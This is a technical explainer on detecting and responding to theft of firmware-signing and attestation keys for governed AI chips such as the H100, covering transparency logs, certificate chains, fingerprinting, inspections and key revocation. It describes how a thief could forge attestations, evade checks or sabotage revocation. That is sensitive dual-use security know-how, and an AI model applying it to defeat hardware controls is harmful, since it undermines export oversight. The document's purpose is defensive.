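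A toy example shows why a one-time key mustn't sign twice. Suppose the message is a single digit *m* from 0 to 3. The private key is two random numbers, *x* and *y*, and hashing each of them three times gives the public key. To sign *m*, the signer applies the hash *m* times to *x* and 3 − *m* times to *y*, then reveals both results. The verifier hashes the first result 3 − *m* more times and the second *m* more times, then compares them with the public key.

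| Message | First half of the signature | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(*x*) | H(H(*y*)) |
| 2 | H(H(*x*)) | H(*y*) |
| 3 | H(H(H(*x*))) | *y* |

Someone who has seen only the signature on 1 can't forge one on 2. He can get the first half by hashing H(*x*) once more, but to get the second he would have to reverse the hash. If the signer uses the same key to sign 3, that signature reveals *y*, and he can then compute both halves of a signature on 2. Real messages are much longer, but Cooper and colleagues warn that signing two of them with the same one-time key also makes forgery feasible.

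The standard therefore requires the signing device to increase its number and store the new value before it releases a signature. It also forbids the device to export the private key, even in encrypted form, which should make the key harder to copy.

Suppose a custodian's ledger contains these five signatures, and a thief has copied the whole private key.

| Number | Firmware version | Fingerprint |
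|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | a41f |
| 1 | 1.1 | 09c7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | e2b8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5d30 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 7c96 |

The thief signs a modified image, whose fingerprint is b83e, and has to give it a number. If he picks 3, it has the same number as version 2.0, and anyone who has both images can see the conflict without consulting the ledger. Whoever compares them may also be able to forge signatures, so a thief who wants to remain the only forger has a good reason not to reuse a number.

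If the thief numbers his forged image 5, it looks like the next release. Only the custodian can tell that it hasn't issued number 5 yet. The custodian's next real release will also be numbered 5, and anyone with both images will then be able to see the conflict. If the thief picks 900 instead, he avoids a conflict for many years, but the number will look odd to anyone who knows that the vendor has released only five versions.

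The custodian would catch all three forgeries from the ledger alone, because b83e isn't in it. The numbers mainly help outsiders, who might notice a problem even if the custodian had no ledger or lied about it.

A repeated or skipped number doesn't prove theft. Cooper and colleagues describe how a device that loses power before storing its new number could reuse the old one. They also mention a small chance that a glitch makes a device skip a number, so a gap in the sequence of releases may have an innocent cause. When two images share a number, the custodian's device is probably at fault if the ledger contains both, and theft is more likely if it contains only one.

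A custodian with several signing devices can give each its own block of signature numbers, as the standard allows. A signature with a number from the block of a backup device that nobody has switched on would then be another possible sign of theft, because it would be very hard to explain innocently.

### Itkis's tamper evidence

*Cryptographic Tamper Evidence* (Itkis, 2003) presents signature schemes that can reveal a theft without a ledger or a log. A test called Div takes two signatures and determines whether one of them is forged. It works even if the thief has learned every secret in the system undetected, but it may not show which one is forged.

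Changing the private key over time doesn't always make a theft detectable from forged signatures. *A survey of key evolving cryptosystems* (Franklin, 2006) describes forward-secure signatures, in which the signer computes each new private key from the previous one and then erases the old one. A thief who steals the current key can't forge signatures for earlier periods, but he can compute every later key just as the signer does, so his later signatures may be indistinguishable from the signer's.

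Fresh randomness can distinguish forged firmware from genuine firmware. In a simple hypothetical scheme, the custodian's device generates a new random key pair for every release. It uses the old private key to sign the firmware image's fingerprint together with the new public key, then erases the old private key. Each signature carries the record of all earlier steps, which a chip can follow back to the first public key in its fuses.

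Suppose that after the fifth release, a thief copies everything. He and the custodian then each sign a sixth image and generate a different random key, so their two histories agree for five steps and then split. The histories in two honest signatures would never split, because the shorter would always be the beginning of the longer. Anyone who compares the thief's history with the custodian's can therefore tell that something is wrong. Both histories are valid and neither is marked as false, but the custodian can tell which is its own.

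The guarantee applies only once the custodian and the thief have both signed firmware after the theft and someone has both images. If the custodian signs nothing after the fifth release, the thief's sixth looks like the normal next release. For a chip that gets new firmware every few months, the evidence might not exist until months after the first forgery. For an old chip that gets no more updates, it might never exist.

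In the simple version, if each step takes 128 bytes, a hundred releases add about 13 kilobytes to a signature, which is small next to a firmware image of several megabytes. The practical difficulties are probably a bigger burden than the added size. Chips would need to check the new kind of signature from the moment they start. The custodian also couldn't let two devices sign independently, or restore an old backup, without splitting the history and causing a false alarm. Itkis built his schemes from ordinary signature schemes and needed no special hardware beyond a source of random numbers.

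### Will an honest party see the forged image?

All of these methods compare a firmware image, or at least its fingerprint, with something else. If a state uses forged firmware only in its own data centre, the custodian has neither to compare, so even a perfect ledger would not reveal the theft.

The thief is more likely to be exposed if he supplies the forged firmware to others. Suppose that each data centre using it carries a 1% chance per year that a copy reaches an honest investigator, perhaps through a defector, a seized shipment or the resale of used chips. With one data centre, the yearly chance of exposure is 1%. With 50, if the risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The 1% is invented, but a careful state might refuse to share its firmware even with allies because each additional data centre adds to the risk.

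If the thief plants forged firmware in a rival's data centre, the chance of discovery depends on how many chips the owner checks. If 20 of 10,000 chips contain it and the owner checks 500 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. Checking every chip would be better, but the owner might not be able to rely on the firmware image each chip reports, because forged firmware could return a copy of the genuine one. The safest method is to read the memory chip on the board directly.

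A Chinese company that discovered spyware with a valid Nvidia signature might conclude that Nvidia had put it there, especially after the 2025 argument over backdoors. It might tell the Chinese government instead of Nvidia, in which case the custodian would never get the sample. A public log would let the company check whether Nvidia had listed the firmware image. If Nvidia hadn't, theft would be more plausible, though Nvidia could also have signed the image secretly and left it out of the log.

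### A log check inside the chip

A chip could refuse to start any firmware that lacks proof of inclusion in a public log. Even a thief with an isolated data centre would then have to publish a forged image's fingerprint before running the image. This would do more than any other method here to expose forged firmware on smuggled chips.

The ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device for checking transparency logs, already works in a similar way. Each firmware image is stored with a proof that the device can check offline. The bootloader, the first replaceable program to run, starts the operating system only if the signature and the proof are both valid. Google's demonstration of firmware transparency also put the check in the bootloader. Barisani's *Implementing transparency in UEFI boot managers* describes work to bring such checks to the programs that start ordinary PCs.

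A thief may be able to use a stolen key to disable the bootloader's check of the log. According to transparency-dev's *armored witness boot*, the ArmoredWitness bootloader must be in the log, and on a device with secure boot it is also signed with the secure-boot keys. A thief with those keys could presumably sign a bootloader that doesn't check the log. The requirement that every bootloader be logged wouldn't stop him, because the code that enforces it would be gone. An AI chip with the same arrangement would be vulnerable in the same way to a thief with its root key.

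The check must be in code that the root key can't replace, such as code the maker fixes in the silicon, or it won't survive the key's theft. This means an update can't add it to chips already sold. The check must also depend on other keys, or the thief could forge the proof as well. A chip might require signatures from the log operator and from five of seven independent witnesses. If the witnesses did their job, the thief couldn't create a private version of the log for his own chips and would have to add his firmware image to the version everyone sees.

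Because such rules are permanent, the chips could no longer accept new firmware if the log closed down or if three of the seven witnesses permanently lost their keys. A vendor could reduce this risk by building in spare witness keys, but each spare would be another secret to protect.

The check would also reveal the forgery without stopping it. Once the thief had the proof, his isolated chips would accept it for as long as they worked, whatever the custodian did next. The custodian would learn from the log entry the image's fingerprint and roughly when the thief logged it, but not what the firmware did, who had signed it or where the chips were.

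## How could attestation reports reveal a silent theft?

A state can run forged firmware in its own data centre without showing it to anyone, but a forged attestation is useful only if a verifier receives it. Each use of a stolen attestation key therefore gives the verifier a report to examine. Because the signature on a forged report is valid, the verifier has to look for conflicts with other information, such as production records, earlier reports or the site's electricity use.

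The details of current chips below come from published research. The claims about which theft each test would catch are mostly inferences from how those chips work.

### The H100's certificate chain

Nvidia publishes little about how attestation works on its H100 processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process by comparing intercepted messages between the chip and its drivers with Nvidia's patents. It reports that during manufacture Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each chip's fuses, where only one security processor on the chip can read it.

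The H100 signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key, which it derives from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia:

- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The chip signs it with the device identity key.
- The device identity certificate identifies the individual chip. An Nvidia signing authority called the provisioner signs it.
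- The provisioner certificate identifies that authority.
- The model certificate comes next and, as its name suggests, covers one model of chip.
- The root certificate is at the top. Nvidia signs it with the attestation root itself.

A verifier gets the attestation and device identity certificates from the chip and the other three from Nvidia's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one. Then it checks the signatures and uses an online Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked any certificates.

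If the certificate chain passes, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for that firmware and driver version and compares them with the report. Nvidia signs the reference measurements under a separate certificate chain, so a thief who has only the attestation root can't change them. He doesn't need to, because he can copy the approved values into his forged report.

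### How far each stolen key reaches

A thief can forge more with a key from higher up the chain. The table follows from the order of the certificates.

| Stolen private key | What the thief can forge |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | Reports from one real chip |
| Device identity key | New attestation keys for the same chip, and reports signed with them |
| Provisioner key | Any number of invented chips of the kind that the provisioner certifies |
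| Model key | New provisioners, and through them any number of invented chips of one model |
| Attestation root | Invented chips of any model |

An operator who wants to fake attestation reports for 1,000 missing chips would normally have to extract the device identity key from each one. If he had the attestation root key, he could instead create 1,000 fake identities on a laptop in minutes.

### Conflicts that a verifier could look for

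If a device key is copied, two machines in different places can report under the same identity. Suppose an operator moves a chip to Germany and leaves a server in Malaysia that sends reports with a copy of the chip's key, while the chip also sends its own. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a challenge comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. If verifiers in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt challenge the same identity at the same moment and both get a reply within 10 milliseconds, two machines must have its key. The verifiers can detect this only if they compare their records, and the test fails if the operator stops the real chip from replying.

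A thief with the attestation root can avoid duplicate identities by inventing new ones, but these will be missing from the manufacturer's production records. The verifier should check the chip's public key against those records, not just its serial number, because the thief could put a real chip's serial number on a certificate for his own key.

Nvidia's revocation service might not catch an invented chip, because the internet standard for such services allows a "good" response for any certificate that hasn't been revoked, even one that was never issued. But verifiers send the service the serial number of each certificate they check, so Nvidia could look for numbers it never used as a sign of theft.

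A firmware fingerprint that is missing from the reference list points to theft of the firmware-signing key rather than the root key, but it can also have an innocent cause. Nvidia has warned that a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some chips of the H100's generation also changes their measurements, which can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. The company says these failures are not a security vulnerability. A verifier that treated every mismatch as evidence of theft would wrongly accuse some owners of repaired chips.

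A chip's claimed location can conflict with network timing. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long signals took to travel between a rented Nvidia B200 and 169 internet measuring devices around the world. They discarded one physically impossible result. The rest placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. An earlier test on another machine had no measuring device close enough, and its results fitted Reykjavik as well as the claimed site in Sofia.

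A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so timing can show that a machine is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. Timing also locates whichever machine has the key, so a server in the claimed data centre with a copied key would pass the timing check.

A site's electricity use provides a check on its reports that doesn't depend on any key. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 busy ones should use several hundred kilowatts. If a site reports 1,000 busy chips but draws only 50 kilowatts, most of them can't be there. If it reports 1,000 idle chips but draws two megawatts, something else is running. The operator might attribute the extra power to other equipment, or waste electricity to make invented chips look real, so this evidence is better for catching large discrepancies than small ones.

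| Conflict | Copied device key | Copied attestation root | Copied firmware-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity in two places | Caught if both copies report | Caught only if the thief reuses a real identity | Missed |
| Identity missing from production records | Missed | Caught if the thief invents chips | Missed |
| Fingerprint missing from the reference list | Missed if the thief copies approved values | Missed if the thief copies approved values | Caught if the chip measures its firmware correctly |
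| Counter that runs backwards | Caught if both copies report | Caught only if the thief reuses a real identity | Missed |
| Location conflicts with network timing | Caught if the reply comes from too far away | Caught if the reply comes from too far away | Caught if the reply comes from too far away |
| Workload conflicts with power use | Caught if the difference is large | Caught if the difference is large | Caught if the difference is large |

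### Genuine chips with malicious firmware

A forged identity has no real chip behind it, so an inspector who looks for the chip will find an ordinary server or nothing. A thief with the firmware-signing key, however, uses a real chip with genuine certificates and a genuine production record. The inspector will find that chip in the right rack with the right serial number, because only its reports about its firmware or activity are false.

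The H100's design should make such false reports harder. The first code to run is fixed in the silicon, and the attestation key depends on firmware measurements. If a thief replaced the earliest firmware he could sign, the chip should derive a different attestation key. That key would still have a valid certificate, and the forged firmware might report approved fingerprints for everything that loads after it. A verifier could catch this by recording each chip's attestation public key under every official firmware version, because the new key would match none of them. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the H100 would behave this way, since most of the code is proprietary.

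On an H100, reading the board's memory chip, as suggested in the previous section, would reveal only part of the firmware. Gu and colleagues explain that the host computer's driver supplies the code for the GPU's control processor when the GPU starts. An inspector would also have to examine the host's copy and make sure that the host actually loads that copy.

### Counters that expose a cloned device

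WebAuthn, the standard behind physical security keys for logging in to websites, includes a simple test for copied devices. The security key can add one to a counter at each login and sign the new value, and the website stores the highest value it has received.

Suppose a thief copies the device when its counter is at 41. The owner then logs in twice, so the last number the website has recorded is 43. If the thief then logs in with 42, the number is lower than the one recorded. The thief could send 500 instead, but then the owner's next login, with 44, would be too low. In either case, the website's operator has reason to suspect that two devices are using the same key, but can't tell from the counter which one is the copy.

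A random value that changes with every use is harder for the thief to get around than a counter, because he can choose a higher counter value but can't guess a random one. Teng and Rasmussen (2024), in *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned*, propose something similar for the messaging protocol Signal. The server keeps a fingerprint that changes as the two phones replace their encryption keys, and it ends the connection if a phone's fingerprint doesn't match. Once the owner's phone has replaced its keys, a copy of the old secrets no longer produces a matching fingerprint. Teng and Rasmussen assume that the attacker copies the phone's secrets only once and that the server checks fingerprints honestly.

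An AI chip could put a similar counter or changing value in its attestations. This would expose a copied device key as long as the real chip continued to report. But a smuggler could avoid a conflict by sending all further reports with the copied key and none from the real chip. Invented chips would cause no conflict either, because each would have its own counter, which the thief could keep increasing.

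### Intel's two revocation lists

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) lets a device prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. It deals separately with published and secretly copied device keys. Brickell and Li (2007, *Enhanced Privacy ID*) designed it to fix a weakness in an earlier scheme, which, when it gave users full anonymity, could revoke a stolen device key only after someone had published the key. As long as the thief kept the key secret, verifiers could not reject signatures made with it.

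The idea is easier to follow with small numbers. Each device has a private key *f*. For every signature it picks a new number *B* and reveals

*K* = *B*ᶠ (mod *p*)

along with a proof that it knows *f* and that *f* belongs to a genuine device. Take *p* = 23 and *f* = 6. If the device picks *B* = 5, then *K* = 8, because 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23. If it picks *B* = 7 next time, *K* = 4. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody who lacks *f* can tell that (5, 8) and (7, 4) came from the same device.

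If someone publishes the key, 6, the scheme's revocation manager adds it to a list of revoked private keys. A verifier who receives (7, 4) calculates 7⁶ (mod 23), gets 4 and rejects the signature.

If the thief keeps the key secret, the manager can't do this. But if a verifier has reason to distrust the signature with (5, 8), the manager can put that pair on a list of revoked signatures. Every device must then prove, without revealing its key, that its own *f* does not turn 5 into 8. The thief can't prove this, so verifiers reject him even though nobody else knows his key. Each entry on the list makes signing slower for every honest device.

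After a public leak, the key itself is enough to identify its signatures. If the theft is silent, the signature list doesn't help detect it, so someone must find a suspicious signature by other means.

The comparison with EPID applies only to device keys. EPID's closest equivalent to an attestation root is its issuing key, which the issuer uses to admit new devices. A thief who copied that key could replace each revoked member with a new one. The comparison also depends on anonymity, whereas an H100's certificate identifies the chip. Nvidia can therefore revoke the certificate without knowing the chip's private key, though it still needs a reason to revoke it.

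### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can avoid relying on signatures alone by visiting the chips. They could choose attested identities at random, find the chip that belongs to each one, disconnect it from outside networks and question it directly. If a fraction *q* of the attested chips are false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false chip is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

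With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of finding at least one false chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters if it is large, so 300 checks are about as informative for a million chips as for 50,000. But the chance depends heavily on *q*. If only 0.1% of the chips are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

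The formula assumes that every check of a false chip exposes it. This is reasonable for an invented identity, because there is no chip to find. Malicious firmware on a genuine chip is harder to spot. If inspectors notice it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one case with 300 checks and *q* = 1% falls to about 78%.

The sample must also be random and unannounced. An operator with two days' notice might bring in real chips or reload genuine firmware. A state that could keep inspectors away from one site could hide all its false chips there.

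Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips, all of them honest, and hides 5,000 smuggled ones that run on forged licences. The hidden chips send no attestations, so they aren't on the list that inspectors sample from. Inspectors would find nothing wrong in their 300 checks, even if they went on to check all 10,000 declared chips. To find the hidden chips, investigators would need purchase records, power data, satellite images or informants.

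### The attestation keys extracted in 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed that they could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors if they had physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. None of the keys came from Nvidia's attestation root or the fuses of its chips, but the researchers said their work also broke GPU attestation.

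The H100's protected mode works only with a similar mode on the server's main processor. Software in a protected area of that processor checks the GPU's certificates and exchanges encrypted data with it. If someone can forge the processor's attestation, a remote customer no longer knows whether that protected area exists, so the GPU's genuine certificates give him much less assurance.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one of the forged Intel reports contained nonsensical measurements, yet Intel's verification gave it the highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with a reference list would have rejected that report, but not one in which the forger had copied the approved values.

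Neither Intel nor AMD treated the result as a flaw it had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of Intel's protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD has made exceptions, though. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described another physical attack as out of scope, but AMD still released mitigations in December 2025.

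Leaving out physical attacks may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security. It is less suitable for export controls, because the suspect owns the building and can have months of unsupervised access to the chip.

Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers know who controls a machine and how well it is protected. The company has since published a more formal version called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's post, this was optional for operators, and the tools were not yet available in 2026. An endorsement would help a bank confirm that its data is in a reputable data centre, but it would be less useful to a treaty inspector, because a state that forged attestations for its own chips would also be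 willing to sign that it controlled them.

Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that researchers had found a way for a malicious cloud host to forge attestation reports on AMD server processors. A false report therefore doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a key.

### Recognising a chip by its physical behaviour

If a device key can be copied, a verifier might want to recognise the chip itself. Small manufacturing differences make two chips of the same model behave slightly differently. In 2026, several groups published ways to measure this.

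Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose fingerprinting GPUs because someone with physical access might extract a chip's keys. Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. A number called the seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The manufacturer or regulator would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale, and later ask the chip for the fingerprint from a recorded seed that had not yet been used in a check.

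Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, using two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight runs as the register and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they made no mistakes, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy had a lower bound of 98.5%.

This result is promising for 24 chips, but the error rate could be a problem in a large scheme. If 1.5% of checks went wrong, a regulator would have about 1,500 false alarms to investigate each time it checked 100,000 honest chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more chips and find out whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport and temperature changes.

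The time a fingerprint takes also matters if the verifier wants to check a chip's location. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, an operator could hide the extra travel time of a chip 2,900 kilometres further away. The operator might gain more time by overclocking the chip or finding a faster way to compute the answer. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem, and they also can't yet rule out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to answer without it.

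The register of answers, unlike a list of public keys, would have to remain secret, because anyone who copied its seeds and answers could reply for a chip that wasn't there. The scheme would replace one secret that a spy could silently steal with another, although the regulator could record new answers from any chips it could still reach.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured how long each of a chip's 142 small processors takes to fetch data from a shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average time, but the pattern across the 142 processors differed enough for a program to tell the chips apart every time. The patterns barely changed after an hour at full load. Because the paper tested only two chips and one hour of load, it is very little evidence that the method would work for a register of thousands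 of chips that will run for years.

Alpay and Alpay used a similar pattern to identify rented GPUs, and it stayed stable on one chip through six hours of heavy use. The two chips they told apart were different products, though, and they note that this doesn't show the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. They also argue that an owner can't use a decoy to pass a chip's location test, because the decoy has a different pattern. That seems too optimistic if the owner can record the real chip's pattern and have the decoy send it. Tee and Happel use changing seeds to prevent this replay.

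*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint that uses small rounding differences in calculations to identify a GPU's model, but not the individual chip. This could expose an ordinary server passed off as an AI chip, but it would not detect one H100 substituted for another.

Physical fingerprints are less useful for detecting a stolen attestation root than they seem, because a complete register of public keys would already expose an invented chip. They would be most useful against a copied device key, which passes a check against the register because it belongs to a real chip. They can't show that a chip's firmware is genuine, as Alpay and Alpay say of their own method.

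Chips already in use are a further difficulty because nobody recorded their fingerprints at the factory. A regulator would have to record them in the owners' data centres, and an owner who had already moved some chips elsewhere could borrow others to register in their place.

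## What should be done when the key is public?

Once a root key is public, the custodian can stop searching firmware and attestations for signs that someone else has it, and work on making as many chips as possible stop trusting it before anyone uses it against them. Nobody has had to do this for a governed AI chip, so the order of steps below is inferred from how the chips work, and the evidence on speed comes from PC firmware and Windows.

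1. Confirm that the key is real and find every product that trusts it.
2. Stop relying on anything the key vouches for.
3. Tell every owner at once.
4. Move willing owners to a new key.
5. Separate the chips that can't or won't move.

### The first days

Testing the key against its public half takes minutes, but finding every product that trusts it can take much longer. After attackers published keys from the computer maker MSI in 2023, researchers found one of them on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). Matrosov and Pagani report that Google researchers found that a key in AMD's first Zen processors was an example printed in a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it until at least the fourth generation.

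Once the key is public, the custodian should stop signing with it, so that any new signature must be a forgery. Verifiers should reject attestations that depend on the key.

The announcement to owners needs a signature from a different key. It should include the fingerprints of all genuine firmware images, because owners can no longer use signatures to recognise them. Until a new release is ready, owners should block every route for loading firmware onto their chips.

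Secrecy has little value after a public leak because attackers can already download the key. With an ordinary software flaw, a vendor often keeps quiet while it writes a fix, since attackers may not know about the flaw. A few quiet days of preparation might also help if almost nobody has noticed the leaked key, as in PKfail, but the custodian can't know who has already copied it.

The longer the custodian waits to disclose the leak, the more chips stay exposed. Suppose cooperative owners hold 900,000 of one million governed chips, and each day they move 5% of their chips still on the old key to a new one. If the custodian discloses the leak immediately, 79% of their chips will have moved after 30 days. If it waits ten days, only 64% will have moved by then, leaving about 130,000 more chips exposed.

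### What has to change depends on the key

| Published key | What has to change | Can a chip's owner block the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation root | Verifiers replace their copy of the root certificate, and the manufacturer certifies genuine chips again | No |
| Licence key | Owners install firmware that contains the regulator's new public key | Yes |
| Firmware-signing key | Owners install newly signed firmware and disable the old key in the chip | Yes |

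The attestation root is the easiest to replace because verifiers decide which root they trust. A manufacturer with a register of every device's public key can sign new certificates for the genuine chips under a new root, without changing the chips' private keys. Without a register, the manufacturer would have to inspect chips to find out which are genuine.

If the licence key leaks, the response must include new firmware that raises the anti-rollback counter. Otherwise, the chip's owner could reload an older version that still accepts forged licences. If each licence needed signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, as Petrie suggests, one leaked key would not be enough to forge a licence.

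### How a chip stops trusting a firmware-signing key

Caliptra is an open design for a security block inside data-centre processors, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that maintains it, lists Google, Microsoft and AMD as committed to using it in their chips. Nvidia contributed to the specification but isn't on that list.

The vendor of a Caliptra chip can prepare up to four keys for ECDSA, a common signature scheme. Call them A, B, C and D. Before manufacture, the vendor makes a list of the hashes of their public halves, and it burns a hash of the whole list into the chip's fuses. Every firmware image carries the list, the public key that verifies its signature and that key's position in the list. As CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out, the code fixed in the silicon then

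1. hashes the list and compares the result with the fuses
2. hashes the image's public key and compares it with the entry at the stated position
3. checks that nobody has blown the revocation fuse for that position
4. verifies the signature.

Suppose someone posts A online. The vendor signs its next release with B, and the owner installs it, restarts the chip and blows the fuse for A. An image signed with A now fails at step 3. If the attacker pretends that A is in B's position, the image fails at step 2 because the hashes don't match. The owner has to install the new release before blowing the fuse, because a chip whose only firmware was signed with A won't start afterward.

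The restart could delay even willing owners. Caliptra can normally update its firmware while the chip runs, but it rejects an update signed with a different key from the one used at the last full start. A company partway through a long training run would have to interrupt it.

Caliptra's measurements also include the position of the key that signed the current firmware, so verifiers can use an attestation to see which chips still run firmware signed with A. But the measurements that CHIPS Alliance lists don't include the revocation fuses, so a chip could report firmware signed with B while still accepting firmware signed with A.

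Spare keys help only if the thief didn't take them too. A custodian that keeps keys A, B, C and D in the same vault could lose all four in one break-in. Caliptra also requires a second vendor signature on each image, from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A thief would need the private key for that signature too. For LMS, one of the two schemes permitted for this signature, CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys on several signing devices in different places.

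The vendor fixes the number of spare keys when it makes the chip. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes this limit for any design whose keys are all provisioned in advance. A vendor can make its root keys last longer by using a second-level key for everyday signing. AMD's Versal chips, for example, store hashes for three root keys but let the owner revoke second-level keys 255 times, according to AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020).

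Revoking A blocks every image signed with it, genuine or forged. The anti-rollback counter has a narrower use, which is to block old, flawed releases signed with a key that is still good.

### What Nvidia does not document

Nvidia's documents confirm that its chips have some form of revocation. The H100 brief lists key revocation, and Nvidia writes that it added "firmware revocation" in the earlier Turing and Ampere generations. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use the security features of the H100's generation can't downgrade from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

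None of these documents gives the number of spare keys or explains who can trigger a revocation, whether the lost key could authorise one, or how an owner can confirm that it worked. "Firmware revocation" might mean only a version counter. Nvidia may have good answers to these questions, but Petrie calls the public documentation on AI chip security "quite limited", and outsiders can't tell whether an H100 could recover from the loss of its root key. A government that wants to rely on the key could insist that Nvidia disclose these details first.

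### When the only fused key is lost

If the chip has no spare key, the custodian can't revoke the lost one without disabling the chip. On AMD's Versal chips, an owner can safely revoke two of the three root keys, but the chip no longer starts if the third is revoked. Replacing the chips would solve the problem, but at $30,000 each, the 900,000 in the example would cost $27 billion.

The MSI leak shows what happens when the fused key can't change. The extortion group Money Message attacked the company in March 2023, claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. It later began to publish the data. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. (Press reports, including Dark Reading's *Leak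 of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, give 116 for the second figure.)

Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key whose hash the PC maker has permanently burned into fuses in the chipset. Anyone with the leaked private keys can sign modified firmware that passes this check. On 8 May Intel said it was investigating, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023). In October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani said devices were still vulnerable to leaks from years before because the hash can't be changed.

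A vulnerable device hasn't necessarily been compromised. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website after the breach and found no malicious changes, but this didn't rule out forged firmware distributed elsewhere.

Caliptra gives owners another defence. An owner can write the hash of its own public key into the chip's fuses, and the chip then refuses firmware unless both the vendor and the owner have signed it. Even if every vendor key were public, an outsider would still need the owner's private key to attack that chip. This does not restrain a smuggler, who owns the chip and can sign the unlocked firmware himself.

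### The race to revoke

An attacker who can already load firmware onto someone else's chip may act before the owner does. The simplest attack is to install firmware that reports accepting the custodian's update but doesn't apply it. The owner could get around this by writing the new image directly to the board's memory and restarting the chip.

Blown fuses are worse because nobody can restore them. CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who can blow fuses in the field, to prevent sabotage, but lets them choose the method. It also allows the chip's ordinary firmware to blow them. If that firmware's signature depends on the leaked key, an attacker could presumably sign a version that disables B, C and D. The chip would then trust only A, the key that everyone has, and revoking A would make the chip unusable. The attacker could also disable all four keys at once, or lock out the owner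 by writing a different key into the owner's fuses.

Raising the version counter is a milder form of sabotage. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, only code fixed in the silicon can raise the counter, and only when a signed image requires it. This protects the counter from buggy firmware, but someone who can sign images could load one with the highest permitted version number. The chip would then reject the custodian's lower-numbered releases.

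The custodian could recover by using B to sign a release with the same maximum number. Every later release would have to use that number too, so the counter could never again block an old release with a known flaw. The custodian could block such a release only by revoking the key that signed it, which would use up a spare.

This is a reason to close the firmware-loading routes on the first day, even before a new release exists. It is also a reason for chip designers to decide in advance which key can authorise a revocation.

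### Would a separate revocation key help?

A separate revocation key could only disable signing keys. The custodian would keep it offline and never use it for firmware, and the fixed code in the chip would blow a revocation fuse only on an order signed with this key. A thief who had key A then couldn't disable the spare keys. The custodian could publish a single order revoking A, and any owner could apply it without trusting the firmware already on the chip.

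Whoever stole the revocation key could use it for sabotage. The chip could refuse to disable its last signing key, but a thief who had both the revocation key and signing key A could still disable B, C and D. Threshold signing would make the revocation key harder to steal.

A simpler rule, which needs no extra key, would let each signing key disable only the keys before it in the list, so B could revoke A but not vice versa. The last key, D, would then be the most dangerous to lose, so the custodian should protect it most carefully and use it last.

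The chip could also require its owner's consent to a revocation. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes another open security design, in which the chip's creator or current owner must endorse a new owner's keys. If a revocation needed approval from both the custodian and the owner, neither a thief with the custodian's key nor a dishonest custodian could disable a chip alone. This would suit a bank that wants to protect its own data centre, but not export controls, because a smuggler could withhold his consent.

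### How revocation has worked for Windows

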